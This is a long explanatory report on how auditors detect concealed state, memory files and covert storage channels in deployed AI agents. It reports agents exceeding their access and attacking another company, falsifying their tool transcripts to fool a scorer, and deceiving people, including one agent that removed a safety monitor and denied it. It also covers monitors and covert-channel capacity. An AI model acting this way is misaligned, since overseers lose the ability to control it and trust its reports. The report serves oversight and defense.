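# Detecting concealed state and hidden storage in deployed AI agents

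## What AI agents store and what it means to conceal it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can carry out tasks over many steps, such as opening a folder, running a command and reading the result. Companies use agents to write code, process documents and handle customers' requests, often on projects that last for weeks. As an agent works, it leaves behind notes, drafts, logs and database entries. The agent's persistent state is whatever later activity can use from this material, and most of it is ordinary and useful. Concealed state is the part, if any, that an agent has deliberately made hard to find or read. An auditor is anyone who examines an agent and its records to learn what it has stored or done, such as a security employee, an outside investigator or the model's developer. Auditors can borrow methods from digital forensics, cryptography,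 steganalysis (testing ordinary-looking material for hidden messages) and research on the internal workings of neural networks. Much of their work relies on the fact that the model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next.

### How an agent runs

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The harness, the software around the model, combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the resulting text, called the prompt, to the model. The model outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. After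 a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This can go on for hundreds of calls, until an output contains no tool call. Each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the model has information from ten steps ago only because the text of those steps is sent again.

Harnesses also manage memory and keep records. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists, among other parts, a context manager that compacts the history, a memory that survives across sessions and an auditable record of what happened. The compacted history is separate from the auditable record. On a long task the context window fills, and the harness has to shorten what the model receives. Past a set threshold, for example, Codex replaces the conversation with a smaller list of items that represents it. *Same Model, Different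 Harness* (2026) treats the window as working space for the next decision rather than as an archive. In the harness it studied, fixed rules shortened old tool results in the model's view while separate files preserved the full run. *Scaling Managed Agents*, from Claude developer Anthropic, describes the same separation in the company's hosted agent service, which keeps an append-only log of events outside the window. A transcript is the record of a run's inputs, tool calls, results and any reasoning that the harness kept. An auditor with a good transcript may therefore have far more of the agent's past to read than the model has in its next call.

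The reasoning in that record can be hard to inspect. Many models work through a task in a scratchpad, which is text they produce before or between actions and which includes their chain of thought. In Codex, the harness receives a summary of this reasoning and an encrypted item. It sends the encrypted item back with the next request, and OpenAI's servers can decrypt it. Compaction produces another opaque item of this kind. A company that runs Codex therefore holds parts of its own agent's state that it cannot read, even though nobody has done anything wrong.

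### Why an agent has to write things down

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model as a memoryless function, $f(p) \rightarrow a$, that takes a prompt $p$ and returns an answer $a$. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change during use, and no variable carries history from one call to the next.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) considers a user who asks a model to secretly choose a number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE". The model's state after that reply depends on the text so far, which contains no chosen number. If the experimenter repeats the game with randomness switched off until the final question, every run reaches that question in the same state. The model can still give different numbers in different runs, so no run had its own number before the question.

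Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, measured this in 17 models. They told each model to think of an integer from 1 to 10 and then, in separate trials, asked about each integer in turn. For an honest player with a fixed number in mind, the probabilities of a "yes" must add up to one:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{“is it } i\text{?”}) = 1$$

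For eleven of the models, the sum was below 0.05 because they denied nearly every number. One version of GPT-4o reached 1.085, but this apparent success did not hold when the range changed. Its sum was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and 0.08 with twenty. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but a more capable model would have the same difficulty because it comes from the arrangement.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of that claim. In one example, a Hangman host can use only the visible conversation, and the board shows "ca_", which fits both "cat" and "car". If the player guesses T, the host must say yes for "cat" and no for "car". But the conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the host's probability of saying yes is also the same and cannot be right for both words, even if the host answers randomly. Such a host must either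 put the secret in the conversation or fail to stay consistent with it.

The experiment followed the proof closely. A scripted player took four turns against the model, and the researchers then split the conversation into copies. In one copy they asked for the secret word. In the others they asked whether it was a particular word from a set of five that all fitted the board. A model passed if it had not leaked the word and confirmed only the one it had revealed. Over 50 games per condition, four open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) passed between 2% and 12% of the time. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve material from past conversation, scored between 0% and 14%, because the word had never been in the conversation. The researchers then gave the models a private block of text, which the models updated every turn and the harness put back into the prompt.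 With the best update method, the pass rate rose to between 76% and 100%. Results were weaker on a second task, in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness (18% to 96%), so private storage is necessary but not always sufficient.

If an agent learns something in one session and uses it in another, the information must have been stored outside the model in the meantime, so an auditor can search the places where it could be. This argument does not cover what training has put into the weights. A model that always picks the same word is consistent without needing a note, and several of the models that Huang and colleagues tested favoured the number seven. Nor does the argument rule out a secret that sits in the visible conversation in a form that readers fail to notice. Stored information may also be hard to spot because it is short. The private blocks in the hangman study typically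 ran to under 100 tokens. Baldelli and colleagues warn that a private workspace gives an agent room for "thoughts" that neither provider nor user can easily examine unless someone builds in monitoring.

### Where persistent state lies

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends that people ask where information is stored, and under what policy, instead of whether a model remembers them. A deployed agent can store information in roughly five places.

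The harness usually loads instruction files first. People write most of them, in plain text, to set out coding standards or working rules. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, they are called CLAUDE.md and can apply to a whole organisation, one user or one project, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Finding such a file does not prove that the model received it. In *Memorix*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same rules in several ways and found that Claude Code ignored a rule file named AGENTS.md, a name other agents use. In three of nine tasks, every run then broke the rule. They also point out that current memory systems keep no record of what they gave the model, and that the file at a given path may have changed since.

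Memory notes are text that the agent writes for its own later use, and vendors encourage heavy note-taking. Claude Code has this feature on by default. It loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file into every session, and the model opens other files when it needs them. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a similar feature in Codex, off by default, in which the software turns earlier conversations into local files of summaries and supporting evidence. Developers who build their own agents can add a memory directory. Its standard instruction, given in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, warns the model that its context "might be reset at any moment" and that it may lose unrecorded progress.

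Working files are by-products of the agent's task, such as code, patches, intermediate results, saved tool outputs, and copies of files the agent has read. They usually make up the largest share of the stored data, and the agent reads them again in later sessions.

Databases hold memory in a more structured form. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) mentions searchable append-only notes and SQLite, a single-file database, as common choices alongside plain text. Some memory systems use vector databases, which find entries that are similar in meaning, so a keyword search of the original files may miss entries the agent would retrieve.

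The last kind of state is held by the model provider, so an auditor who has only the operator's disk will miss it. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, OpenAI saves model responses for 30 days by default but exempts conversation objects, which let an agent continue across sessions and devices, from that limit. OpenAI also keeps logs for monitoring abuse, ordinarily for up to 30 days.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses an even broader definition of persistent state. It includes permissions, login credentials, lists of open commitments and the audit records themselves, since each can shape or authorise what an agent does next. The paper surveyed 435 works and found that researchers had focused more on how agents accumulate and retrieve state than on how it is governed.

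### Unread, unsanctioned, encrypted and disguised storage

It is easy to call any surprising file "hidden". Four different things can be meant, and they come apart in practice.

An agent's storage may go unread simply because nobody has looked at it. For users who do not know what Claude Code's memory feature has saved, Anthropic's troubleshooting advice is to open the folder, where everything is plain text. An agent that fills a documented folder with two thousand mostly dull notes has concealed nothing, even if one of them would alarm its operator.

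Storage is unsanctioned if the agent keeps information somewhere without its operator's permission, as happened in several incidents in 2026. This depends on the rules and not on how the data looks, so even a readable file with an accurate name is unsanctioned if the agent wasn't allowed to write there. Storage can only be judged this way if someone has set a rule, and many operators never say where an agent may keep its notes.

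Encrypted storage can't be read without a key, but its presence is usually visible. It may also be part of the vendor's design. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that in early June 2026 Codex began to encrypt the instructions a main agent passes to its subagents (helper agents that take on parts of a task), so developers who opened the session history found an unreadable string in place of the task description. OpenAI had not given a reason, though preventing rivals from copying the instructions and protecting users' privacy are both plausible. The vendor, not the agent, chose to encrypt them. An auditor who treated every unreadable string as a warning sign would therefore spend most of their time investigating encryption that the vendor had built in.

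Disguised storage hides data inside ordinary-looking material, such as a photograph, a paragraph, or a block of code comments. The technique is usually called steganography, and the material is called the cover. It aims to conceal that the message exists at all. Disguise can be combined with encryption. In deniable encryption, the holder of a device can plausibly deny that a given secret exists, for instance because it sits in a hidden volume, an encrypted area whose contents look like unused random data.

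Of these labels, only disguise comes close to implying that the agent concealed something, and even then someone else may have done the disguising. The other labels can also apply to an agent that did just what its makers intended.

### Three questions for the auditor

An auditor who suspects concealment has three questions to answer. Does hidden information exist? What does it say? Was it hidden on purpose?

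Suppose an agent has maintained a firm's invoicing program for a month, and an auditor finds a file in the project folder with one line of 400 random-looking characters that nobody on the team recognises. It could be a test value, a compressed log or an encrypted item that the harness saved. The transcript shows that the agent wrote the line and read it back at the start of four later sessions. That is fair evidence that the line carries information, but the auditor still doesn't know what it says. A colleague then notices that the line is in a common text encoding and decodes it, finding some customer account numbers and a reminder about a failing test. The auditor still doesn't know why the agent encoded the text. It may have done so because an earlier tool had garbled accented names, because an instruction file required it, or because it was keeping the numbers from a reviewer.

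The reverse can also happen. Suppose the auditor can't decode the line, but the scratchpad from that day contains a plan to keep the note from the reviewer. The auditor then has strong evidence of the line's purpose but none of its content. The encoding may even have failed, leaving no content in the line.

An agent's explanation of why it wrote a file is weak evidence by itself, because the model generates it from a new prompt that includes the question. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for treating such a later report as proof that the reason existed earlier. He also cautions that behaviour can look deceitful without having that purpose. For example, a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it will trade and stay silent a quarter of the time, though nothing in its design favours silence. To show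 purpose, an auditor needs evidence that the concealment depended on its effect, such as an agent hiding notes when a reviewer would see them and leaving them in the open otherwise. Even that would not show where the idea came from, since a prompt or the training data may have supplied it.

Tests for hidden information mostly check whether any exists, and three measures describe how well they do this. Recall is the share of real cases that a test finds. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real cases, and it depends on how common real cases are among the items tested.

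## Unsanctioned storage found in AI agent incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They coordinated the attack on a message board that agents had set up, without permission, inside a server on OpenAI's research network. OpenAI staff had noticed an earlier version of this board in May. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published accounts of the incident. The closest study of the board is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

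### Two months of readable notes

The server ran Artifactory, a program that keeps copies of software packages so that agents without internet access can still install them. Many separate runs shared the same server and login. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first file that an agent wrote there to 20 April. The first note addressed to other agents followed on 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not reach a protein database file it needed and left the message "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" A day later, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI had given them the login for installing packages, so they did not have to break into anything.

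The notes were plain text in files. They were unsanctioned because OpenAI had meant the Artifactory server to hold packages, not to let separate runs communicate. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board and other agents reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI describes no action that followed. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the server. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which respond. Responders traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit software flaws. They also recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

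Agents kept using the server heavily until it became unavailable late on 4 July. Responders then found an account, repositories and plug-ins that agents had created. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and had a rebuilt server running on 6 July. According to OpenAI, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" at that time to the leaders responsible for detection and response. OpenAI's responders had found the board and understood what it was eight days before the outage investigation, but the finding was not passed on.

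Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new board. The rebuild had erased the old messages, but the model behind most of these agents had gone through training while the first board was in use. OpenAI later reviewed the recorded reasoning from training and found that the training had reinforced this kind of improvised communication.

On the new board, agents wrote their messages as folder names. The first on what became the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", a request for help with a task that seemed impossible. Such messages are abbreviated English, not a code, but they are hard to follow without knowing the task. METR thinks agents began them with "zz" because their usual tool listed folders in reverse alphabetical order, which put the messages at the top. Someone trying to hide the messages would have put them lower in the list. One agent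 did call the board a "covert mailbox" in its scratchpad, and few people would look for conversations in a package store. But the agents seem to have used folder names simply because they had permission to create folders. Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

About 1,200 agents used the main board by 13 July, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual account activity connected with Artifactory. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside company, and on 20 July the two firms established that they were probably investigating the same incident.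 OpenAI announced this on 21 July. The company had not known about the breach for a week (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

On the day of the alert, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a part of the server anyone could read, and used them to regain administrator access. The later agents did not need to have taken part in the earlier activity, or to run the same model, to use what was stored there.

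No agent told a human about the cheating or the attack. METR had a model search the transcripts for agents that considered doing so, and it found between three and six.

OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Under its new procedure, unauthorised coordination between runs is a reason to escalate, and responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company believes its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI has had the chance to improve that monitoring with this incident in mind. The May and June sightings suggest that a better detector would have helped only if someone had been obliged to act on its alerts.

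### What METR and Redwood examined

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between late July and mid-August. They concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. Their first source was a copy, made by OpenAI on 20 July, of the part of the server that held the main board. The copy contained about 20 million files and folders, of which roughly 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz".

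Most of those 1.2 million entries were fragments, because entries had a character limit and agents split larger files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After reassembly, METR counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. It expects a few hundred more files and a few thousand more messages among the entries it couldn't classify, which brings the total to "over 70,000" messages and files.

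Investigators can decode stored files without examining most of them. METR identified 5,855 files and its software decoded 4,489, but the team ran or inspected far fewer. Most of the decoded files were compressed archives, but 28 were in a format produced by OpenSSL, a common encryption program, so a casual reader could not have read everything on the board.

Selecting entries by their shared "zz" prefix worked because the agents kept to the convention, but it would miss any message without the prefix. METR therefore worked with an OpenAI researcher to check the other 18.8 million entries, which did not look like deliberate communication. In a random sample of them, more than 90% seemed to come from agents trying to cheat on security tasks, and fewer than 5% looked like normal use of the server.

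The second source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, with the agents' full reasoning. METR had about 80 at the start of its first visit and about 285 by the end, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, METR tried to find who had written 15 sampled messages about the attack, but succeeded for only three. OpenAI searched more closely and succeeded for six, then repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the set held about 30% of the relevant activity.

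For the third visit, OpenAI used a broader rule and pulled all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned both the board's location and the prefix. Some were already in the earlier set. Selecting transcripts for contact with the storage, rather than for signs of harm, worked much better. It also changed the findings, because METR learned only on this visit that agents had successfully altered some of their own tool records.

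### How complete the transcripts were

METR tested the larger set by randomly sampling 100 messages from the board, excluding files, and having an AI agent search for the action that wrote each one. The searching agent found the exact action for 93 messages. It traced six more to an agent in the set but did not find the action, in some cases because the transcript ended too early or a reset of the agent's working environment had erased the relevant part. It could not trace the remaining message.

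From this METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. A short calculation supports the figure. Suppose that agents outside the set had really written 5% of the messages. The chance that a random 100 would include no more than one of theirs is

$$0.95^{100} + 100 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{99} \approx 0.04$$

so a gap that large is unlikely, though not impossible. The share of activity that the transcripts actually record is lower, at a bit over 90%, since many of them have pieces missing. A separate estimate put the loss from resets alone at 3% to 4%.

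These percentages describe one board. The sampling started from messages the investigators already had, so it could not reveal a store nobody had found. Agents also used another board on the same server, about five hours older than the main one, and some passed files through outside services or Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board's location held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication on Artifactory. METR considers this consistent with what it saw but did not check it carefully. METR's only evidence about channels outside Artifactory comes from its transcript scans, which suggest that those channels carried a small minority of the traffic.

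The copy may also have been altered, because OpenAI took it on 20 July, a day after agents had again held administrator rights over the server and could probably have changed or deleted messages. METR saw agents try to delete messages during the week it studied but saw none succeed. It had no transcripts from 19 July. METR thinks significant alteration is unlikely, because the agents had little reason to do it, but says it cannot rule it out. Keeping records on a system the agents could not write to would have removed this doubt.

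### Altered tool records

While some agents worked on breaking into other systems, others worked on falsifying their own transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, METR found clear evidence that an agent had made the record show a false tool call or result. In one, a command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small trials like this, obvious to a person reading the passage.

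METR searched mostly with classifier sweeps, in which a language model reads every transcript and flags a specified behaviour. An early sweep for deception missed the altered records. After finding examples in follow-up work, the team wrote a sweep for tampering and ran it on all the transcripts. That sweep led to the 96 cases but missed several others the team already knew about, including one by the agent that had founded the main board. METR attributes the misses mainly to complicated background processes that the model had difficulty following.

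The 7% is therefore a minimum. The sweep's recall can't be measured because there is no complete list of alterations to compare its results with.

METR also looked for subtler or more extensive alterations and found none, but it could not rule them out, because a sufficiently good alteration might leave no trace in the transcript. It doubts this happened mainly because the trials it saw were crude, and if agents had progressed from those to tampering that erases its own traces, there should be some cases in between. Agents also had to take visible steps to set up the alterations METR knew of. This argument is fair for a group that published its methods on a shared board, but it would be weaker for a single agent that had no reason to tell anyone.

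Many agents also sought to change entries already in their transcripts. They could edit some log files, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately, so those edits did not change what METR read. METR saw no successful changes to past entries up to 13 July, but it cannot say whether any occurred in the following week, when agents gained further access.

OpenAI's report states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding of false tool results in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Both statements can be true if the monitors read a different log or if OpenAI was describing other runs, but OpenAI does not explain which.

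METR searched for agents planning to manipulate their own chain of thought to fool the scorer and found no evidence of it. At least 20% of the agents discussed tampering with their transcripts, often very directly, in text that OpenAI was keeping. Without that text, the investigators would have had strange outputs and little idea of their purpose.

### Relying on AI to read the evidence

Three people could not read more than a thousand long transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free model access from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages. People spot-checked the results, but METR says it had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent".

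It describes the analyst agents' judgement as much worse than a human researcher's. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

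GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model. METR noticed no case of the analysts lying but is not confident that it would have caught one. An error or lie by the analysts would matter most for rare behaviour, where one missed passage can change the conclusion. Totals such as the number of messages depend less on the analysts' judgement, since fixed text-matching rules produced many of them.

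METR could check some of its agents' analysis against known answers. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so METR's agents estimated them from moments when an agent in the transcripts saw a clock. The team then tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them from the others. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. There was no comparable test for the summaries of what the agents in the transcripts had intended.

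### Who the agents were trying to fool

In all the cases METR saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering with transcripts was to deceive an automated scorer. Each ExploitGym task requires a flag, a piece of secret data that proves the agent has broken into its target. Within hours of starting the main board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and so expected a scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended route. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the agents put much of their effort over the following week into defeating one, including by trying to alter records.

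Agents often wrote about getting past automated security checks. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people, mostly misleading descriptions on material sent to Hugging Face. This weakens the case for calling the board concealed state, since its users were not hiding it from an auditor. The finding is less reassuring about the transcripts, because a falsified tool result misleads a person who reads it whether or not the agent meant to deceive a person.

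All of this happened in testing, not in a product customers were using. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests so it could measure what the models could do. The main model was a research prototype it did not plan to release. Many of the 898 tasks also seem to have been impossible. There were 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its production harness and standing instructions could cut the rate at which agents compromised infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would build such a board.

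### The view from Hugging Face

Hugging Face had to reconstruct the same attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts the company's security signals helped flag the intrusion. Staff then tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, and finished the analysis in hours. They say it would usually take days.

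*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups between 9 and 13 July. The agents had been working from a hijacked machine at an outside cloud provider, and part of the evidence came from some of their logs, which Hugging Face recovered from that machine while stopping the attack. Staff matched these logs with records from their own platform. The agents had split up and encrypted many of the programs and commands they sent, and staff deciphered most of them with help from GLM-5.2. The agents had also used public datasets on Hugging Face's own site as storage for passing results back to themselves.

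The 17,600 actions are only those that Hugging Face could recover, so the true number may be higher. Most of the recovered actions failed (Fortune, 2026). *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Hugging Face lists the amount of evidence defenders must interpret among the main effects of such attacks.

Hugging Face had records of the agents' actions but not their reasoning, and it inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, which later read the reasoning, looked at 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour for recruitment. It tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%. METR did not check these labels in detail, but they suggest that Hugging Face's account was incomplete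 and that more action logs might not have filled the gap.

### Disputes over access

OpenAI set the date range for the outside investigation and agreed on seven questions with METR and Redwood. The investigation did not cover the boards that agents had used in training since May, the break-ins to OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, or the quality of the company's response. The investigators could not query the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of its drafting decisions.

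Critics argued that work done on these terms was not truly independent, because METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill. They also objected to the small team, the narrow window and the use of a model from the incident as the main analyst. However, OpenAI invited the team back twice with more data after METR pointed out gaps, and METR regards the arrangement as a good precedent.

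The objection to the scope seems the strongest. METR tested its coverage of one board in one week, but more sampling from that week cannot show what agents stored in May and June, or what they did with administrator rights on 19 July. For those periods, the public has only OpenAI's account, which METR did not verify. Forlini also notes that this account omits the prompt the agents received and the examples of early messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a conference.

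### Reused accounts in a British test

A smaller case came to light on 28 July at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models were deliberately given internet access. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

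One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had created. Later agents found and used these. None of this was stored on AISI's or the model provider's machines, so a search limited to those systems would have missed it.

AISI discovered this through its general security monitoring, not by looking for stored notes. The monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. It has since begun checking past evaluations for similar activity it may have missed.

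Some of the deception targeted people. One agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to argue for it. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI is unsure how far the agent took the situation to be a fictional test. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes a case from routine engineering work that OpenAI disclosed in October. An agent's changes had removed a safety monitor, but when the user asked directly, the agent denied removing it.

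## Where to look and which records to trust

An auditor starts by listing every place the agent could have written to, then works out which records of its activity the agent could have changed. Both steps depend mainly on the agent's permissions, so an operator can do much of this work before anyone suspects a problem.

### What agents leave on disk

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on its user's machine and takes instructions through chat services such as Telegram. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed it on a virtual machine and copied the disk before and after each of a series of actions to see what had changed. Nearly all of the agent's files were in one hidden folder in the user's home directory.

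In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) studied three programs that run language models entirely on a personal computer. LM Studio is a desktop application, Ollama is a server that other programs can call, and llama.cpp is the underlying engine both use. Murtuza gave each one ten prompts, shut the machine down and searched the disk.

| Software | Record | What it can show | Limits |
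|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Session transcripts | Messages, tool calls, results, and any reasoning the provider returned | Deleting a session only renames its file |
| OpenClaw | Runtime logs | Which tools ran and when | OpenClaw deletes logs older than 24 hours |
| OpenClaw | Memory notes and search database | What the agent had saved for later | Edits made outside the agent's tools leave no entry in the transcript |
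| OpenClaw | Scheduled-task files | Actions that no user had just requested | They cover only tasks set up through the scheduler |
| OpenClaw | Settings and their backups | Model, permissions and chat channels at roughly known dates | They show what the agent could do, not what it did |
| LM Studio | Conversation files | Every prompt and response, with times | Calls from other programs go into a separate store |
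| Ollama | Command-line history | Prompts that a person typed | No responses, and no prompts from other programs |
| llama.cpp | The operating system's command history | The launch command and any prompt in it | Nothing typed in interactive mode |

Murtuza recovered all ten prompts and responses from LM Studio's files. Ollama's history file held all ten prompts but no responses. llama.cpp's interactive mode left no recoverable text on disk, because it kept the text only in working memory, which is lost when the program closes.

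These tests imitated a person at a keyboard. An agent normally reaches a local model through its programming interface, and Ollama's history file does not include those calls. Ollama's server log may contain the text of prompts, but only if someone has switched on detailed logging. The same disk could therefore hold a full history of a person's prompts but almost none of an agent's.

The most serious gap in OpenClaw's files is the prompt, which the software assembles for each call but does not save. Gruber and Hilgert suggest rebuilding it from the transcript, which includes the contents of files the agent read or wrote with its tools. The result is approximate, and the method fails where the user has edited a memory file directly. Their catalogue covers only the disk, because they did not study working memory or network traffic.

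An agent doesn't always store the same thing in the same place. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw, when asked for a reminder, could create a scheduled job or edit a text file of recurring duties, depending on the context the model had been given. The folder layout stayed the same from run to run, so a catalogue is still useful.

Such catalogues now cover the main coding agents too. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) lists the files that Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity CLI keep in the user's home directory, including transcripts, prompt histories, settings and databases. The settings also name the outside services each agent can use. Auditors need those names because agents in both the OpenAI and AISI incidents left material on other companies' systems.

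But a catalogue lists only the places where the software normally writes. An agent that can run commands can write anywhere its account has permission to, so an auditor needs a more general way to think about storage.

### Any shared resource can be storage

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to stop a program that handles a customer's confidential data from leaking it to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages was not enough. If one program can lock a file and another can check whether it is locked, the first can send the second a yes or a no by locking the file or leaving it unlocked. Lampson called paths that were not designed to pass information "covert channels."

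The US Defense Department adopted the idea in its 1985 criteria for evaluating secure computers, and its National Computer Security Center published a guide to covert channel analysis in 1993. In this usage, a covert storage channel exists when one process can change a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another can detect the change. Any such location counts, even one not meant for data, such as a file's name, size or date, or the amount of free space on a disk. The message board on OpenAI's package server fits the definition because agents could create folders and other agents could list them.

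The Defense Department was worried about communication between two programs with different security clearances. The same analysis applies to an agent, although the sender and receiver may be the same agent at different times.

One standard method in the 1993 guide is the shared resource matrix, which Richard Kemmerer introduced in 1983. The analyst lists every attribute of every shared resource as a row and every operation a process can perform as a column, then marks in each cell whether the operation reads the attribute, modifies it or does both. An operation counts as reading an attribute if its result depends on that attribute, even indirectly. An attribute is a candidate channel if the sender can modify it and the receiver can read it. The analyst then checks whether the receiver could tell the sender's changes from everyone else's and whether the two could coordinate their timing.

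For an agent that maintains a firm's invoicing program, one row might be the delivery-notes field in the customer database. If the agent has one tool that updates the field and another that reads it, the field is storage, even if nobody thinks of it as part of the agent's memory.

The next step is to estimate capacity. The guide includes a simple formula for the speed of a channel:

$$B = \frac{b}{T_s + T_r + 2T_{cs}}$$

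$b$ is the number of bits passed each time (usually one), $T_s$ is the time to set the attribute, $T_r$ is the time to read it, and $T_{cs}$ is the time the computer needs to switch between the two processes. If setting and reading take 2 milliseconds each and each of the two switches takes 3, the total is 10 milliseconds and the channel carries 100 bits per second. The 1985 criteria treated rates above 100 bits per second as high and rates below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings.

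That lower threshold is far too high for an agent that works for weeks. One bit per second adds up to 324 kilobytes in 30 days. The private notes that let models play hangman consistently were under 100 tokens long, or very roughly 3,200 bits, and such a channel would carry them in less than an hour. For notes, a location's capacity also matters more than its speed. A location with $N$ distinguishable states holds $\log_2 N$ bits, so a folder name of 200 characters, each chosen from 64, holds 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes. A thousand such names would hold 150 kilobytes, even if every folder were empty.

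The method rarely proves that a list of channels is complete. The matrix contains only the resources and operations the analyst knows about, and it is only as detailed as the system description the analyst works from. An analysis of the documented commands will miss a channel that depends on how the disk hardware behaves. The 1985 criteria therefore required developers to make a "thorough search" for storage channels and to measure or estimate the capacity of those they found.

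Those developers at least had a fixed design to study. An agent can install a package, write a new tool or open an account with an outside service in the middle of a task, and each of these steps adds rows and columns. The operator usually gets further by shortening the list, removing write access that the task doesn't require. Auditors can then focus most of their effort on the places that remain.

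### Encrypted state from model providers

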